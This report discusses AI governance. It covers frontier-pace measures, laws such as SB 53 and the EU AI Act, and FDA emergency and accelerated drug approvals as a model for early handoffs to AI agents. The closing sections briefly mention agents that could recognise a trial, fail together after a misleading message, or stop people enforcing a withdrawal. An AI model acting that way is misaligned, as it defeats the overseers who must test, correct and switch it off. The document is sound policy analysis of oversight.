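OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the process. In October 2025, Sam Altman gave March 2028 as the target date for a fully automated researcher. A company that began a two-year validation in December 2026 would finish nine months after that target date.

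Anthropic treats AI research as automated once its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or once automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic may still not be close to its own threshold, because it clarified in July that the overall pace must increase dramatically, and that the threshold doesn't apply if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

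Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting this process by having companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain:

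| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other. But even if they were too low by half, the waits would provide much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

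A predictor couldn't build much of a record in that time either. If the payment company installs 20 changes a day, 14 days produce 280 verdicts. By the 3/n rule, a clean record over those 14 days would put the failure rate below about 1%. A clean record over 90 days would put it below about 0.17%, but showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take four years. A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the evidence shows. The training delay is more like a condition, because Anthropic says it won't start training until it is satisfied.

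Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. But the wait lets a company practise holding back a model that its researchers want to use, and an inspector could check fairly easily whether it had done so. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing policy proposals on how fast AI development should go.

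### Who could enforce a wait

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get government approval before it trains or releases a general-purpose AI agent. The main laws instead require companies to publish their plans, report failures or have their work checked:

| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
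| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Check before sale that a system meets the rules, usually by the company itself | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The EU's high-risk rules come closest to prior approval, but they cover particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model only after the model is on the market. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but it is mostly about content.

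SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose them. A developer that expects a penalty for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less, and if the framework includes an exception for when rivals are careless, the developer can use it without breaking the law. The fines are also small. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million, and the law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. In the two-company example, a penalty that size wouldn't change either company's choice.

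The Illinois audits could provide some of the verification that companies need to trust each other. But a yearly audit might not discover a January handoff until December, long after the company had taken its rival's customers. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a handoff within days. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators of this kind, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

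The federal proposals of autumn 2026 differ in how easily the government could stop a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei goes further in his November essay, where he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a power to block internal training and use as well as public releases when the risk is unacceptable.

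Even this differs from a reactor licence, because a company could go ahead unless an official objected. It could still work like one if the mandatory tests required enough evidence before a company could start. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over nearly every use of it, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

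Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that liability is enough by itself. In the example, liability alone would be enough only if it raised a company's expected cost from 20 to more than 30.

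*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own proposal, in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing.

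A national rule would still leave competition between countries. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long this will take, America's lead would run out before anyone could finish validating a predictor, and the US could wait without being overtaken only under an agreement that included China.

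### When competition rewards caution

Companies don't always lose by holding back. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced its training delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading, the company had been listed for less than a month, its price had recently fallen below the offer price, and investors had heard rumours over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise does show that a company can announce a delay without driving its investors away.

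The Straits Times reports that the delay also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company that wants to protect its models from theft has a selfish reason to do that work, even if its rivals skip it.

Competition for staff can also spread responsible practices. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of these practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are far too low, so encouraging others to copy them doesn't justify racing towards superintelligence. He adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit.

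Customers reward caution most reliably when they would suffer from the failure themselves. The payment company loses money whenever a repair agent causes an outage, so it has good reason to pay more for an agent whose predictor has 30,000 checked verdicts than for one whose predictor has only 300. A supplier that had waited to build that record could win the contract. But the payment company has much less reason to pay for protection against an agent that helps design a dangerous successor, because nearly all of that harm would fall on other people.

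## What early drug approvals show about acting before proof

If a rival is close, a company or government may want to act on a predictor's prediction before anyone has finished checking the predictor. Medicine has formal rules for acting early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials have shown that it helps patients. It has two routes for drugs without that proof, one for emergencies and one for serious diseases where measuring the real benefit would take years.

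### The two routes

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the emergency route. The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA can then authorise a product if four conditions hold:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
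- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

"May be effective" is a deliberately lower standard than ordinary approval requires. In the first 13 months of the COVID-19 emergency, the FDA issued more than 400 authorisations for products from ventilators to vaccines. The kinds of evidence behind them varied (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021).

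Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, doesn't require an emergency. It is usually based on a surrogate, an early measurable result that stands in for the outcome people care about. For a cancer drug, shrinking tumours may stand in for longer life. The FDA must judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and neither the agency nor Congress has said how likely that is. The company must then run a confirming trial to find out whether patients benefit.

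### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients. FDA (2020) lists its evidence. The drug acted against the virus in laboratory tests, and a brief report described improvement in 100 Chinese patients who took chloroquine, a closely related drug. A French study of 20 patients found that the amount of virus, a surrogate for recovery, fell over six days compared with a non-randomised control group.

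Later studies didn't consistently find that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus faster, and a randomised trial with 150 patients found no difference. In the RECOVERY trial, run from Oxford University, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received only the usual care. The difference may be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out any meaningful reduction in deaths. They announced this on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorisation ten days later.

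The authorisation produced almost no useful evidence. By late May, the government had sent out about 2.4 million week-long courses of the drug. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to their patients, but the government had reports on only 1,763 patients, about 32% of whom had died. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug had killed some of them, saved some, or made no difference. The RECOVERY trial could measure the drug's effect because it assigned patients to treatments at random.

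The first COVID-19 vaccines had to meet the same legal standard, but the FDA asked for much stronger evidence. In guidance that PharmTech's *FDA Issues Guidance on Emergency Use Authorization for COVID-19 Vaccines* dates to 6 October 2020, it asked companies for large randomised trials, with at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

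The standard "may be effective" is therefore loose enough to cover both a study of 20 patients and a trial of 43,000 people. The FDA had good reason to ask for more evidence for the vaccines, because hundreds of millions of healthy people were going to take them. A regulator of AI agents could similarly ask for more evidence as more people are exposed to an agent.

Even the vaccine trials were too small to reveal rare harms. One had about 21,000 people in its vaccine group, so by the 3/n rule it could easily have missed a side effect that occurs in fewer than 1 in 7,000 people. Doctors recognised that the vaccines sometimes cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received them.

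### Makena and aducanumab

Makena is a hormone injection that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent premature birth. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, after a study of 463 women in which about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA treated later births as a sign that babies would be healthier. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women meant to confirm the benefit found none, either in the timing of births or in the babies' health.

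According to the FDA, its drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, held in October 2022, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 April 2023. Makena had been on the market for 12 years, including about four after the trial failed. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market. In earlier cases, companies had given in once the agency made its intention clear.

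The confirming trial had begun in 2009, before the approval, but it took about nine years. Few American women would risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the real drug, so the researchers recruited most participants in Russia and Ukraine.

Aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested that the drug had slowed mental decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers voted against the drug in November 2020, but the agency granted it accelerated approval in June 2021, using plaque removal as the surrogate. It gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm the benefit.

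In January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it was dropping aducanumab and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit, to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments. One of those, lecanemab, also targets amyloid and has full approval, so the surrogate may have some value. But because the aducanumab trial was never finished, nobody knows whether the drug helped the people who took it.

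The US health department's inspector general later looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, singles out aducanumab, Makena and a drug for muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or its advisers. Three in 24 isn't a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because the investigators chose ten of the drugs after hearing concerns about them. The report recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

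### How often later trials confirm the benefit

The most detailed figures are for cancer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) follows every cancer use that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (AACR, 2024) summarises a study of approvals from a shorter period, each with at least five years for its confirming trial. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers all diseases.

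| Accelerated approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| 46 cancer uses, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| All diseases, 1992–2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |

Full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. The FDA sometimes accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Tibau and colleagues found 102 cancer uses that had gained full approval, of which only 34 had been shown to extend life. AACR reports that 63% of the 2013–2017 group gained full approval, although only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit.

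Cancer drug uses that lost their early approval had kept it for a median of 3.8 years, and a quarter had kept it for nearly eight years or more. Failed trials had even less effect outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight uses for which a confirming trial failed. Three gained full approval because other trials succeeded. Only one lost its approval because of the failure, and that took more than 11 years.

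Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the wait for full approval. Tibau and colleagues found that uses of cancer drugs took a median of 2.8 years to gain full approval if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Some of this difference may be because companies start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law requires companies to report their progress about every 180 days, and lets the FDA withdraw a drug by a faster procedure if they don't conduct the trial diligently. The FDA's 2025 draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, proposes that a trial count as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a reasonable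 completion date, and is progressing well enough to meet it.

Makena's trial would have met at least the first of these conditions in 2011. If a trial will have difficulty keeping participants once the drug is on sale, the draft says the FDA may go further and require the trial to finish enrolling before approval, which would have dealt with Makena's main problem.

### What slow approval costs

These failures don't show that the FDA should always have waited. The FDA authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use more than eight months before fully approving it in August 2021. In the first weeks after the emergency authorisation, about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19.

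Cancer patients have also gained from early access. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. These patients received drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. The researchers estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life. But 17% of patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval, and fewer than half took a drug for a use in which it extended life. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

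Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. If the FDA had abolished the early route because most of the drugs on it did little, patients would have lost those three as well. Similarly, a few early handoffs to agents could be worth a great deal and most very little. That is a reason to have an early route for agents but not to open it to every developer.

Regulators also tend to hear more about harmful approvals than about harmful delays, because patients who suffer a side effect can blame the drug, while those who die before a good drug arrives may never have heard of it. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to refuse permission, while companies would press it to hurry.

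### A verdict as a surrogate measure

A predictor's verdict on a new agent is also a surrogate for what people care about, which is how the agent will behave over years of use. It is a weaker surrogate than tumour shrinkage because doctors measure tumours in patients who have taken the drug, while a predictor may judge an agent that nobody has run. Cancer researchers can also look back at decades of confirming trials, but there is no comparable record for verdicts on agents.

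Even with that experience, the surrogates for cancer drugs are often misleading. In Tibau and colleagues' study, 30 (23%) of the 132 cancer uses with a final outcome ended in withdrawal. A patient with a few months to live may reasonably accept those odds. The payment company might accept them for an agent that can do only a little damage, but nobody should accept them for a superintelligent agent.

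A rival's progress would be the emergency used to justify an early handoff. Unlike a virus, which doesn't spread faster because the FDA has authorised a vaccine, a rival may well speed up when it learns that a competitor has permission to hand over early. The rival could then cite that permission as an emergency that justifies its own early handoff, and each exception would be used to justify another.

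We should therefore judge the benefit of a handoff by whether it would reduce the danger that the rival creates. Suppose hostile agents are breaking into payment systems through newly discovered flaws, faster than engineers can install fixes. Letting the payment company's repair agent install security fixes unattended would directly reduce that danger, but letting it redesign the company's products to keep up with a competitor would not, even if the competitor were far ahead.

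### Terms for an early handoff

The drug cases suggest five conditions for acting before proof. The first is that someone other than the developer should decide whether there is an emergency. In medicine, the health secretary declares the emergency and the FDA then judges each product, so a company can't cite the emergency to authorise its own drug. AI companies' current policies, by contrast, mostly leave each developer to judge how its rivals' conduct affects its own obligations.

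Separating the roles doesn't guarantee independence. The request to authorise hydroxychloroquine came from an office in the same health department as the FDA, while the president was publicly promoting the drug. A government that wanted to use an agent itself would have the same conflict of interest. An independent commission could declare the emergency, or at least publish its own assessment before the government did.

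The FDA also reviews data on possible emergency products in advance, and can authorise one when an emergency is likely but has not yet happened. AI developers could likewise submit a predictor's validation record and the design of any agent they might need before an emergency began, so that the regulator had more than a few days to find faults.

The permission should cover only what the emergency requires. Hydroxychloroquine's authorisation covered only hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kg and couldn't join a trial. But the drug was already on sale for other diseases, so doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19 anyway, which weakened these limits. Similarly, a limit on the repair agent would have little effect if anyone could rent the same model without that limit.

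The permission should also expire on a fixed date. The FDA's emergency authorisations have no such date, and normally last until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes them. The declaration for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines took effect in March 2020 and outlasted the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. Accelerated approvals can also last longer than planned. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, including 18 that had passed the deadline for their trials.

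An expiry date means the company has to justify keeping an approval, so the regulator doesn't have to justify ending it. The company could keep selling Makena while the FDA spent more than two years making its case for withdrawal. If the approval had lapsed when the trial failed, the company would have had to win its argument before selling any more. The payment company's permission could likewise last 90 days and be renewed only if new evidence supported it.

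A confirming test should run from the first day, and it needs a comparison group. The payment company could randomly assign each security fix to the agent or to an engineer, and count how many fixes in each group cause outages. If 1% of the engineers' fixes cause outages, the company would need about 2,300 fixes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent's rate is twice as high. At 20 fixes a day, that would take 230 days, which is longer than the permission lasts. Five similar companies could finish in 46 days by pooling their results, as the hospitals in RECOVERY did.

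Managers may want to end such a test early. After regulators authorised the vaccines, the makers offered them to people in the placebo groups, which was fair to those people but made long-term comparisons between the groups harder. Random assignment is fair only while nobody knows whether the agent or the engineers do better, so the payment company should agree in advance on the result that would end the test.

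The regulator also needs to be able to withdraw an approval quickly. The FDA ended hydroxychloroquine's authorisation ten days after the RECOVERY announcement, partly because the law let it act as soon as the conditions for authorisation no longer held, and partly because the office that had requested the authorisation now wanted to end it. An AI company whose income depended on an agent would probably contest the withdrawal, as Makena's maker did, so the agent should stay switched off during any appeal. The regulator would also have to confirm beforehand that it could overcome the practical obstacles to withdrawing an AI system.

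### Where the comparison fails

Most of a drug's direct harm falls on the people who take it, and they can usually choose not to. Under an emergency authorisation, the FDA has to ensure, as far as practicable, that patients know the product's significant risks and that they can refuse it. An AI agent may harm people who have never heard of it, such as the customers of another company whose servers it damages. They can't refuse, so the regulator would have to weigh the risks for them.

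US law also protects the makers of many emergency medical products from most lawsuits, to encourage them to supply the products. Giving AI companies the same protection would be a mistake, because liability is one of their reasons to be careful.

A drug's harm also builds up one patient at a time. If hydroxychloroquine had been much more dangerous, doctors could have stopped prescribing it after the first few thousand deaths, and the pills still in warehouses would have hurt no one. But copies of an agent can all fail on the same day, for example after receiving the same misleading message, and the regulator may not know about every copy. An agent may also be able to recognise a trial, which a drug cannot do.

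The comparison therefore works best for agents like the one that installs security fixes, whose mistakes are visible within days and mostly repairable. It works worst when a rival seems about to build a superintelligent agent, which is when developers would argue hardest for an exception. An expiry date and a power to withdraw approval don't help if the agent can stop people from enforcing them, and the test meant to confirm that the agent is safe could itself cause the disaster. A government that declared an emergency would do better to use its powers to stop the rival, if it could, than to authorise a second untested agent.
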